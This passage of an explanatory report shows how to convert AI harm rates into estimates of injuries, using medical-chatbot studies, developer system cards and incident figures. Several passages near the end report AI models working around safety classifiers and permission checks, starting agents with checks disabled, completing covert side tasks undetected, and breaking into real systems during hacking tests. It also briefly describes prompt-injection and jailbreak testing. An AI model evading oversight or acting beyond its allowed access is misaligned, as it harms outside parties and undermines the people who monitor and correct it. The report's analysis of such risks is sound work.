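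Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The numbers needed to treat were 18.1 visits for diagnostic errors and 13.9 for treatment errors. Korom and colleagues then multiplied by Penda's 400,000 visits a year:

400,000 ÷ 18.1 ≈ 22,000 visits with a diagnostic error averted

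400,000 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 29,000 visits with a treatment error averted

The arithmetic is correct, but the number of visits used is probably too large. Penda's clinics recorded 87,931 visits in the 79 days of the study, or about 400,000 a year, but that counts every type of visit. The study excluded several types, including dental visits, telemedicine and requests for over-the-counter medicine. At the clinics it covered, about 62% of visits were eligible. Applying the results only to that share gives about 13,800 diagnostic and 17,900 treatment errors averted a year.

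The totals also lack a range. Treating the error rate without the tool as exact gives a confidence interval for diagnostic errors of about 9,500 to 33,000 visits out of 400,000.

A more basic problem is that the physicians judged errors from the notes. Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error (kappa was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The tool led officers to write longer notes, about 600 characters instead of 490 by the end of the study. It may therefore have averted some "errors" only by getting officers to document good decisions better.

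When Korom and colleagues called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' answers are also a poor measure of harm. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

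### A trial that counted treatment failures

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the same clinics whose main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians then decided which cases were treatment failures, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

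Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. But the groups weren't spread evenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the tool group was larger, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more.

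The table puts the two studies on the same scale. The error rates follow from the published NNTs and relative reductions.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 without the tool | Per 1,000 with the tool | Difference per 400,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, 2025 | 345 | 290 | 22,000 fewer |
| Treatment errors, 2025 | 566 | 494 | 29,000 fewer |
| Not feeling better, 2025 | 43 | 38 | 2,000 fewer, not significant |
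| Treatment failures, 2026, raw | 20 | 22 | 600 more, not significant |
| Treatment failures, 2026, adjusted | | | 2,000 fewer (5,200 fewer to 400 more) |

The trial did find better notes. Reviewers of 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the diagnosis as appropriate when the officer had the tool (odds ratio 1.74), with similar results for treatment plans (1.71) and completeness (1.68). Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost. But the trial found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, including whether officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out an improvement.

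The trial may have been too small to show a clear effect on patients. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but the estimated effect was about half that size. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), trial co-author Bilal Mateen says treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care" and that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

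The 14-day follow-up may also have been too short. The same article describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted the clinical officer to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If the officer had missed it, the boy might well have seemed fine 14 days later. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda's standards were already high, that officers in the two groups could share ideas, and that much of what determines a patient's recovery happens outside the clinic.

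Another explanation is that most errors of the kind the physicians counted don't injure anyone. Without the tool, about 57% of visits in the 2025 study had a treatment error, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if every failure had followed an error, that would be one failure for every 28 errors. Averting 29,000 average errors would then prevent at most about 1,000 treatment failures within 14 days. The tool's red alerts are meant for the most serious problems, so the errors it averts may be more dangerous than average, which would fit the trial's estimate of 2,000 fewer failures. The ratio is rough because the two studies covered different months and different samples of patients.

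These explanations are compatible, and the trial can't separate them. It does show that 29,000 is not a good estimate of the number of patients who benefit. Even the most favourable end of the trial's interval is 5,200 fewer treatment failures, and many of those would be lingering symptoms rather than injuries. Likewise, if a different tool had added 29,000 errors a year, it would be wrong to report 29,000 injured patients.

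### Sound answers and poor decisions

P1 × P2 counts only injuries that begin with a harmful response. People can also be harmed when they misunderstand a sound answer or leave out a fact that would have changed it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, mostly web search.

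Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. As an estimate of how often users would miss every relevant condition, the models' own error rate of 5.1% was too low by a factor of about 13. Tests made up of difficult prompts usually give estimates that are too high.

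Information was lost on both sides of the conversation. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left something important out of their first message. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions, of which about a third were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

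The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right care, which matters more for safety. Most participants chose wrongly with or without a chatbot, and those with one chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases. The study therefore gives no sign that these chatbots made people more likely to seek the wrong care than their usual sources did.

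To include sound responses, the formula needs a second term:

probability of harm = P1 × P2 + (1 − P1) × P0

P0 is the probability of an injury after a response that a grader would pass. If P1 and P2 are both 1% and P0 is 0.1%, then out of 100,000 responses, about 10 injuries follow harmful responses and 99 follow acceptable ones. Many of the 99 would probably have happened without the chatbot, so the comparator matters even more for acceptable responses than for harmful ones.

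Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario showed no relationship to those of the human participants. The human participants were not real patients, and Reiter warns in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that people who are actually ill care more about the answer and bring their own knowledge and preconceptions. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

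Trained users lose information too. In the NOHARM study, physicians left out many of the appropriate recommendations a chatbot gave them. At Penda, the tool's effect changed with how people used it, although the underlying model stayed the same. In the first month of the 2025 study, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached officers, told them how often they left red alerts unresolved, and fixed technical problems that had delayed the advice. In the following weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. A P2 measured with one group of users may therefore be wrong for the same group a month later.

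### Unsafe answers to millions of patients

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked four chatbots 222 medical questions in late 2024. A physician judged each answer and marked it unsafe if any part could harm a patient who acted on it. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. Draelos and colleagues combine the lowest rate with an estimate of how many Americans ask chatbots medical questions:

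43 million × 5% ≈ 2 million unsafe responses a month

They conclude that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice. This claim concerns P1 and exposure, not injuries, but it's easy to misread as millions of people harmed.

The estimate is rough even as a count of responses. It assumes one question a month from each of the 43 million people who ask at least one medical question a month. If they asked four each, the same rate would give 8.6 million unsafe responses. The 5% rate is also for the safest of the four chatbots and is based on 11 unsafe answers. Its Wilson interval is 2.8% to 8.7%, or about 1.2 to 3.7 million unsafe responses at one question per person.

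The choice of questions probably raises the estimate. Draelos and colleagues left out questions that ask for general knowledge and used only questions that ask for advice, because these have the most potential for harm. Most of the advice questions came from search-engine suggestions, and each was a single short message with no details about the patient. Real users may give more context, or less accurate context.

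P2 is probably small for many of these answers, because they are dangerous only to some of the people who might ask. One chatbot suggested potassium-rich foods for high blood pressure, which can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease but is reasonable advice for many others. Another recommended water, soup or herbal tea for mucus in a child's throat, which is unsafe for a young baby but not for a ten-year-old. Draelos and colleagues list the worst possible outcome of each answer and say that it isn't necessarily the most likely one. These outcomes include infant death, so even a small P2 would matter a great deal for a baby.

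The calculation also has no baseline for comparison. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often physicians give unsafe answers, though they think the rate is probably far below 5% because a physician can see the patient's records and ask questions. Many of the 43 million would have searched the web instead, so a comparison with physicians alone wouldn't give the number of additional injuries.

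These results justify concern and further study. To estimate how many injuries resulted from the 2 million unsafe answers, researchers would need to know how many recipients were vulnerable, how many followed the advice, and what happened to them.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports start from the injury, so they don't require an estimate of P2. A well-documented case can prove that a type of harm is possible and show which safeguard failed. Staff at Penda can file a safety report about any patient, and they filed 12 during the 2025 study. Two concerned deaths, including that of a baby with low oxygen for whom the tool had issued several red alerts. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but the baby's case led them to the problem with alert visibility,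 which they could not have found by testing the model's answers.

Estimating a rate of harm from incident reports requires knowing how many people used the system and what share of injuries people report. Suppose an incident database lists 40 injuries from a chatbot. The true number is 80 if people report half of all injuries, but 40,000 if they report 1 in 1,000. A news story could also double the number of reports without any change in risk.

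Reiter notes that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but had no comparable requirement for chatbots when he wrote. Websites such as the AI Incident Database and the Human Line Project collect cases from the public and the media, but most people have never heard of these sites. Draelos and colleagues suspect that the worst cases are especially likely to go unreported, because few people would think to look through the patient's chatbot history after a catastrophe.

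Active follow-up finds more events than staff reports do. Penda's staff filed about 3 safety reports per 10,000 visits in the 2025 study. In the 2026 trial, researchers phoned patients and found 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths among 9,691 patients, or about 34 events per 10,000. The two counts aren't equivalent, because the trial included hospital stays unrelated to the quality of care. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 events to the tool.

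A database of AI incidents also leaves out injuries that happen because nobody used AI. The other death in Penda's safety reports was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer didn't have access to the tool. It was running in the background for comparison and had produced several red alerts that nobody could see. Penda could count both kinds of case because it knew which officers had the tool. The group with it had 7 reports and the group without it had 5, far too few to show a difference.

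Health records can supply the missing denominator. Reiter describes a study by Olsen and colleagues that searched psychiatric notes in Denmark, covering 1.5 million people, from September 2022 to June 2025. The study found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for instance by strengthening a delusion. That is fewer than 0.1% of the patients who used the psychiatric service. This is a rate per psychiatric patient, not per chatbot user, since many of the patients may never have used a chatbot. It also misses harm to anyone who didn't mention a chatbot to their doctor, whose doctor didn't write it down, or who never sought psychiatric care.

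## What does a complete conversion look like?

The chatbot in this section and all figures about it are invented. A company plans to release a chatbot that answers health questions. It tests the chatbot on a random sample of 4,000 questions that people already ask online, and physicians judge 12 of the answers harmful (0.3%). They also judge web search answers to another 4,000 such questions and find 8 harmful (0.2%). The company estimates that 5% of harmful answers lead to an injury, whether they come from the chatbot or a web search. It expects 10 million interactions in the first year, each consisting of one question and one answer.

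| | Chatbot | Web search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Harmful answers that lead to injury | 5% | 5% | |
| Injuries per 1,000 interactions | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Injuries in 10 million interactions | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The gross figure of 1,500 estimates how many injuries will follow the chatbot's harmful answers. The company needs it to plan for complaints and compensation. The excess of 500 estimates how many more injuries there will be than if the same people had searched the web, and it matters more for deciding whether to release the chatbot. The excess gives an NNH of 1 ÷ 0.00005 = 20,000 interactions. The reciprocal of the gross rate, about 6,700, isn't an NNH.

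### Does the chatbot add any injuries?

The difference of 0.1 percentage points comes from 12 harmful answers against 8. Its simple 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.32 points, and Newcombe's method gives almost the same result (−0.13 to 0.34). If the other inputs are exactly right, the first interval corresponds to a range from 600 fewer to 1,600 more injuries than with search. These data don't show whether the chatbot adds injuries or prevents them.

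The company could have foreseen this. A guide for medical researchers, *Statistical primer*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each group to detect a difference between two proportions:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, n is about 39,000 questions per group. With only 4,000 per group, the power is about 14%.

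The required number of questions grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large (0.25% against 0.2%) would take about 141,000 per group. If related questions come in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the requirement from 39,000 to about 74,000. Putting the same questions to both systems can lower the number, to about 20,000 if the two systems' failures have a correlation of 0.5.

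Existing tests are much smaller than this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per group, while the largest of the eight test suites analyzed has 2,100. Comparisons with people can be smaller still. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a reviewer judged 8 of a model's 50 answers about radiation oncology harmful (16%), compared with 19 of 150 from clinicians (13%). The difference wasn't significant, and by the formula above, detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,700 answers per group.

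Kaur recommends choosing, before the test, the smallest difference worth detecting. The company could do this by working backwards from injuries. If it considers 500 additional injuries a year unacceptable, it needs a test that can detect a difference of 0.1 points.

### Combining the uncertain factors

The other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose physicians put the share of harmful answers that lead to injury between 1% and 25%, and the sales team expects between 5 and 20 million interactions. Multiplying all the lowest values, and then all the highest, would give a range of roughly 90 to 26,000 gross injuries. This range is too wide because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

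Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, notes that a desk calculator is enough when the inputs are multiplied and each has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each range can then be written as a factor k, so that it runs from the central value divided by k to the central value multiplied by k. If the inputs are independent, the squares of the logarithms add up:

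ln K = √((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)²)

| Input | Central value | 95% range | k | (ln k)² | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of the chatbot | 0.3% | 0.17% to 0.52% | 1.75 | 0.31 | 9% |
| Harmful answers that lead to injury | 5% | 1% to 25% | 5 | 2.59 | 77% |
| Interactions | 10 million | 5 to 20 million | 2 | 0.48 | 14% |

The total is 3.38, so ln K is 1.84 and K is 6.3. The gross figure therefore ranges from about 240 to 9,400 injuries. The injury risk accounts for 77% of the uncertainty, and even a perfect measurement of the harm rate would only narrow the range to between 260 and 8,700.

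One input won't always dominate like this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that all four main inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Its experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

It also matters whether the three central values are medians or averages, because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail that pulls its average above its median. If they are medians, 1,500 is the median number of injuries and the expected count, which is an average, is about 2,300. If they are averages, the expected count is 1,500 and the median is about 970. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Britton, Al Hassan and Ring) shows that the choice between median and average can reverse a decision between two spacecraft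 designs. It also warns that experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. If the physicians did the same, the range of 1% to 25% is much too narrow.

The formula doesn't work for the excess, because the difference between the harm rates may be negative and a negative number has no logarithm. The usual alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw a harm rate for the chatbot and another for search, each from a distribution that fits its test result.
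2. Draw one injury risk and one number of interactions, and use them for both systems.
3. Subtract the search rate from the chatbot rate, then multiply by the injury risk and the number of interactions.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results.

Treating the ranges above as lognormal around their medians gives a result between about 900 fewer injuries than search and 4,400 more. The median is about 400 more and the average about 750 more. The chatbot causes more injuries than search in about 81% of the runs, which is some evidence against it but far from conclusive.

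The simulation also shows what further research would achieve. If the company tested 39,000 questions per group and found the same two rates, the range would be about 60 to 3,100 additional injuries, so it would know that the chatbot probably adds injuries but not how many. A study of what people do with harmful answers would narrow the estimated size of the effect, but the chatbot would still reduce injuries in 19% of the runs.

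Both methods assume that the inputs vary independently, but people who trust the chatbot may use it more and follow its advice more often. If the logarithms of the injury risk and the number of interactions have a correlation of 0.5, the range for the gross figure widens to 180–12,500. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* leaves out a similar link, between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, but it takes all the inputs for each run from the same expert, which keeps one person's pessimistic estimates together. It also recommends modelling extreme outcomes separately, because its ranges cover only uncertainty about the average.

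### If the injury risk differs between the systems

The company assumed that a harmful answer is equally dangerous whether it comes from a chatbot or a search. But a search returns several pages, so a reader may notice that they disagree, while a chatbot gives one confident answer. On the other hand, the chatbot may more often advise seeing a doctor.

| Injury risk after a harmful chatbot answer | Injury risk after a harmful search result | Additional injuries with the chatbot |
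|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 500 |
| 5% | 3% | 900 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 0 |
| 3% | 5% | 100 fewer |

The chatbot's harm rate is 1.5 times that of search, so the excess disappears if harmful search results are 1.5 times as likely to cause injury as harmful chatbot answers. The physicians' range of 1% to 25% easily allows for a difference that large. Even a very large test of the answers therefore couldn't settle which system injures more people.

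In the second row, the chatbot causes 1,500 injuries and search causes 600, a ratio of 2.5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses logarithms to divide such a ratio among its factors. Here the harm rate contributes a factor of 1.5 and the injury risk a factor of 1.67, so the harm rate accounts for 44% of the increase and the injury risk for 56%. The company could therefore reduce injuries as much by making people more likely to check answers as by improving the answers.

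### Counting injuries by severity

So far a rash and a death each count as one injury. Suppose the physicians divide the injuries into three classes:

| | Chatbot | Web search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 1,400 | 880 | 520 more |
| Major injuries | 95 | 110 | 15 fewer |
| Deaths | 5 | 10 | 5 fewer |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 more |

The chatbot now causes more injuries but fewer deaths. To say which system is worse overall, someone has to decide how many minor injuries are as bad as a death. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which means multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity and adding the results. They acknowledge that this requires a scale of harm suited to the setting.

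Railways have used such scales for years, and Wu and colleagues also give more weight to more severe errors in their test of medical advice. Under older definitions from RSSB, the British rail safety body, one death counts as much as 10 major injuries or 200 of the more serious kind of minor injury. On that scale, the chatbot's total is 5 + 95/10 + 1,400/200 = 21.5 and the total for search is 25.4, so the chatbot is safer. Different weights can reverse the result. If one death counted the same as 3 major injuries or 30 minor ones, the chatbot's total would be 5 + 95/3 + 1,400/30 = 83.3 and the total for search would be 76, so search would be safer.

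A weighted sum lets a company compare many options and set a single limit. People who refuse to state weights still have to make the same trade-off when they choose. But the total doesn't show who suffers which harms, and changing the categories or weights can change it even when the harms stay the same. RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021) reports that RSSB changed its injury categories and weights in January 2021. Totals under the old weights therefore aren't comparable with totals under the new ones.

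Some researchers reject adding severity scores. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates answers from 0 to 5 ("stop your insulin" is a 5). The scale only ranks severity, so two answers rated 2 don't add up to one rated 4. The study therefore uses the highest rating in each answer and separately counts how many kinds of risk the answer contains.

Counting harms separately by severity can also show an effect that a single count obscures. For the NATALEE breast cancer trial, Buonaiuto and colleagues calculated a number needed to harm (NNH) of 10 for side effects of any severity but 3 for severe ones. Most patients had some side effect with or without the added drug, so counting all side effects equally understated the drug's harm.

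The drawback of separate counts is that each has fewer events. The company can't estimate 5 deaths in 10 million interactions from 12 harmful answers, so that figure would depend almost entirely on the physicians' judgment. A weighted sum doesn't avoid this problem, because it gives the most weight to the class with the least data. It seems best to publish the counts first, then a weighted sum with its weights, and to check whether other weights change the conclusion. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out vital medical information, makes a similar check, and three of its main findings hold with or without weights for the urgency of the case.

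### A model reporting table

Readers can redo the calculation only if the company publishes every input, including the ones it guessed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Where data are scarce, it favors broad bands, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, over a precise probability. The table below follows this approach for the invented chatbot.

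| Item | Value | 95% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One question and one answer | | Company's definition |
| Harmful answers, chatbot | 12 of 4,000 (0.3%) | 0.17% to 0.52% | Random sample of online questions, graded by physicians |
| Harmful answers, web search | 8 of 4,000 (0.2%) | 0.10% to 0.39% | Second sample, same graders |
| Difference in harm rates | 0.1 points | −0.12 to 0.32 points | Calculated from the two rows above |
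| Correlation between questions | None assumed | Unknown | Not measured |
| Grading errors | Not corrected | Unknown | No second review |
| Injury risk after a harmful answer | 5% | 1% to 25% | Physicians' estimate |
| Difference in injury risk between systems | None assumed | Unknown | No data |
| Injuries after acceptable answers | Left out | Unknown | No data |
| Interactions in the first year | 10 million | 5 to 20 million | Sales forecast |
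| What users would do otherwise | All would search the web | Unknown | Assumption |
| Injuries after harmful answers | 1,500 | 240 to 9,400 | Log-scale calculation |
| Additional injuries compared with search | 500 | 900 fewer to 4,400 more | Simulation |
| NNH compared with search | 20,000 | No single range, because the difference may be zero | 1 ÷ 0.00005 |
| Additional injuries by severity | 520 more minor, 15 fewer major, 5 fewer deaths | Unknown | Physicians' estimate |

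## What do AI developers and regulators report now?

Developers publish some of the rows in that table, but across several documents. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards. A risk report gives an assessment of how likely a company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Developers occasionally also publish figures on how people use their products.

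### Rates in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins its safety results with Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real conversations. It reports the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow and compares the result with that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without the finished product's extra safeguards. OpenAI again warns that these aren't rates for average traffic, and it says the same of its tests of how the model treats users under 18.

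These scores can't show a trend over several years either. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards because its tests, graders and policies change. It introduced the difficult conversations because recent models had come close to perfect scores on the older tests. The scores show that Astra does at least as well as Sol on the same prompts, but not whether ChatGPT's failure rate in real use has fallen since last year.

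The card gives more precise figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document. OpenAI reports that the share of these attacks the model resists rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This means successful attacks fell from 37.7 to 2.1 per 1,000 attempts, an 18-fold reduction that is easy to miss in the original percentages. The text gives no uncertainty interval for either figure.

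OpenAI measures these rates per attack written by its own automated attacker. Predicting the number of successful attacks in real use also requires knowing how often agents encounter attacks this good, which OpenAI's test doesn't measure. If 1 page in 100,000 contained one, agents that read a billion pages would encounter 10,000 attacks, and about 21 would succeed against Astra, compared with 377 at the earlier rate. If the share were 1 page in 10 million, the expected number of successful attacks against Astra would be 0.2.

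OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The intervals cover chance variation on prompts of that kind, so they don't give a range for the rate among ordinary users. In another test, the model passes only if it resists every attempt by an automated attacker, so the result means little without the number of attempts.

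OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The card's overview gives only this ratio, so a company that uses coding agents can't tell from it how common such behaviour is.

Forecasts from replayed conversations are the closest thing to absolute rates in these cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.056% for harassment. OpenAI says it has used this method in release decisions and expects to rely on it more.

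Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic notes which version it used in each test, which matters because a failure rate measured on Mythos may overstate the rate for Fable's users. The instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website also improved its handling of harmful requests, so a business that builds on the model without them may see a higher failure rate than the website's users do.

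Anthropic also reports a rate from real work inside the company. Its monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, very occasionally, starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs), or fewer than 100 per million. The summary doesn't give the number of cases or completions, so readers can't calculate an uncertainty interval.

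The 0.01% limit applies only to what the monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Some published rates measure how often safeguards intervene, not how often they fail. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, in which case an older model answers instead. That would be fewer than 50,000 of every million sessions. Some of the requests that trigger the safeguards are harmless, because Anthropic set them to be cautious. If the rate later fell to 2%, that could mean fewer false alarms, fewer dangerous requests, or more dangerous requests getting through.

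| Published figure | Unit | Source of the data | Comparator | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 0.21% of prompt injections succeed | Attack | Automated attacker | Earlier result, 3.77% | None in the text |
| OpenAI: half as many serious flags | Flag | 54,000 simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | None in the overview |
| Anthropic: unwanted actions, under 0.01% | Completion | Monitored internal use | None | Upper limit only |
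| Anthropic: safeguards trigger, under 5% | Session | Sessions with Fable 5 | None | Upper limit only |

Google DeepMind has used a format that is even harder to convert. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without either model's violation rate. Such a change could be a small part of the total rate or most of it, as in Cochrane's example of a rise of two percentage points.

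For the most serious dangers, developers mainly report capability levels. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biological and chemical dangers and its ability to improve AI. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These ratings describe what a model could do for an attacker, but the probability of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one and how well the safeguards hold.

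### Four incidents and two denominators

In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, which are unusual among the figures developers publish because they affected real third parties.

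Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 per 47,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in another set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

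The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower than the first, although the model behaved no better. Most of the added transcripts came from situations where a break-in was much less likely. The first denominator is more useful for predicting what would happen if a tester made the same mistake again, but even that prediction would be rough. The exact interval for 3 in 141,000 is about 4 to 62 per million. It assumes the transcripts are independent, but all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

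Neither figure measures the risk to customers. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and they had been told that their targets weren't real. The larger scan could also have missed incidents that left no signs of internet access, because its first stage searched for those signs and passed on only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review.

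### ChatGPT users in distress

Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI's October 2025 post about sensitive conversations estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which gives

800 million × 0.07% = 560,000 people a week

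800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week

Adding the two figures would count some people twice, since a person can show both kinds of sign. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly total would be a worse mistake, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

False alarms could also outnumber real cases, as they can for any rare event. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of users would produce 800,000 false cases, more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledged that small errors matter here but gave no confidence interval.

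The 1.2 million figure counts people whose messages showed signs of being suicidal, whatever ChatGPT answered. Even with perfect detection, it wouldn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of them may have been suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have received good advice. If all of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT too, it didn't increase the number of people in distress. It could still have made things worse for some of them, or for people whose messages showed no sign of distress.

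OpenAI's test results don't give a reliable estimate of how many of the 1.2 million people a week received a bad answer. In the same post, OpenAI said that its updated GPT-5 gave compliant answers in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million gives 108,000 people a week. But OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so 9% is probably much too high for an average conversation. The calculation also ignores that a person who has many conversations has many chances of getting a bad answer, which pushes the estimate too low. The post doesn't show which error is larger.

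To estimate harm, researchers would need to compare an outcome such as suicide attempts among similar people with and without access to the chatbot. OpenAI's figure would then help estimate exposure, because it gives the rough size of the group in which a difference would matter most.

### Conversations that could disempower people

Anthropic's January 2026 disclosure is a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A model rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

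| Severe potential to distort | Rate | Conversations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | about 1,140 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |

Some conversations may be counted in more than one row, so between 1,140 and 2,100 had severe potential of some kind. Sampling error explains little of the uncertainty. The 95% interval for beliefs is about 0.072% to 0.080%, and a different grading model or a slightly different definition of "severe" could easily move the rate outside that range.

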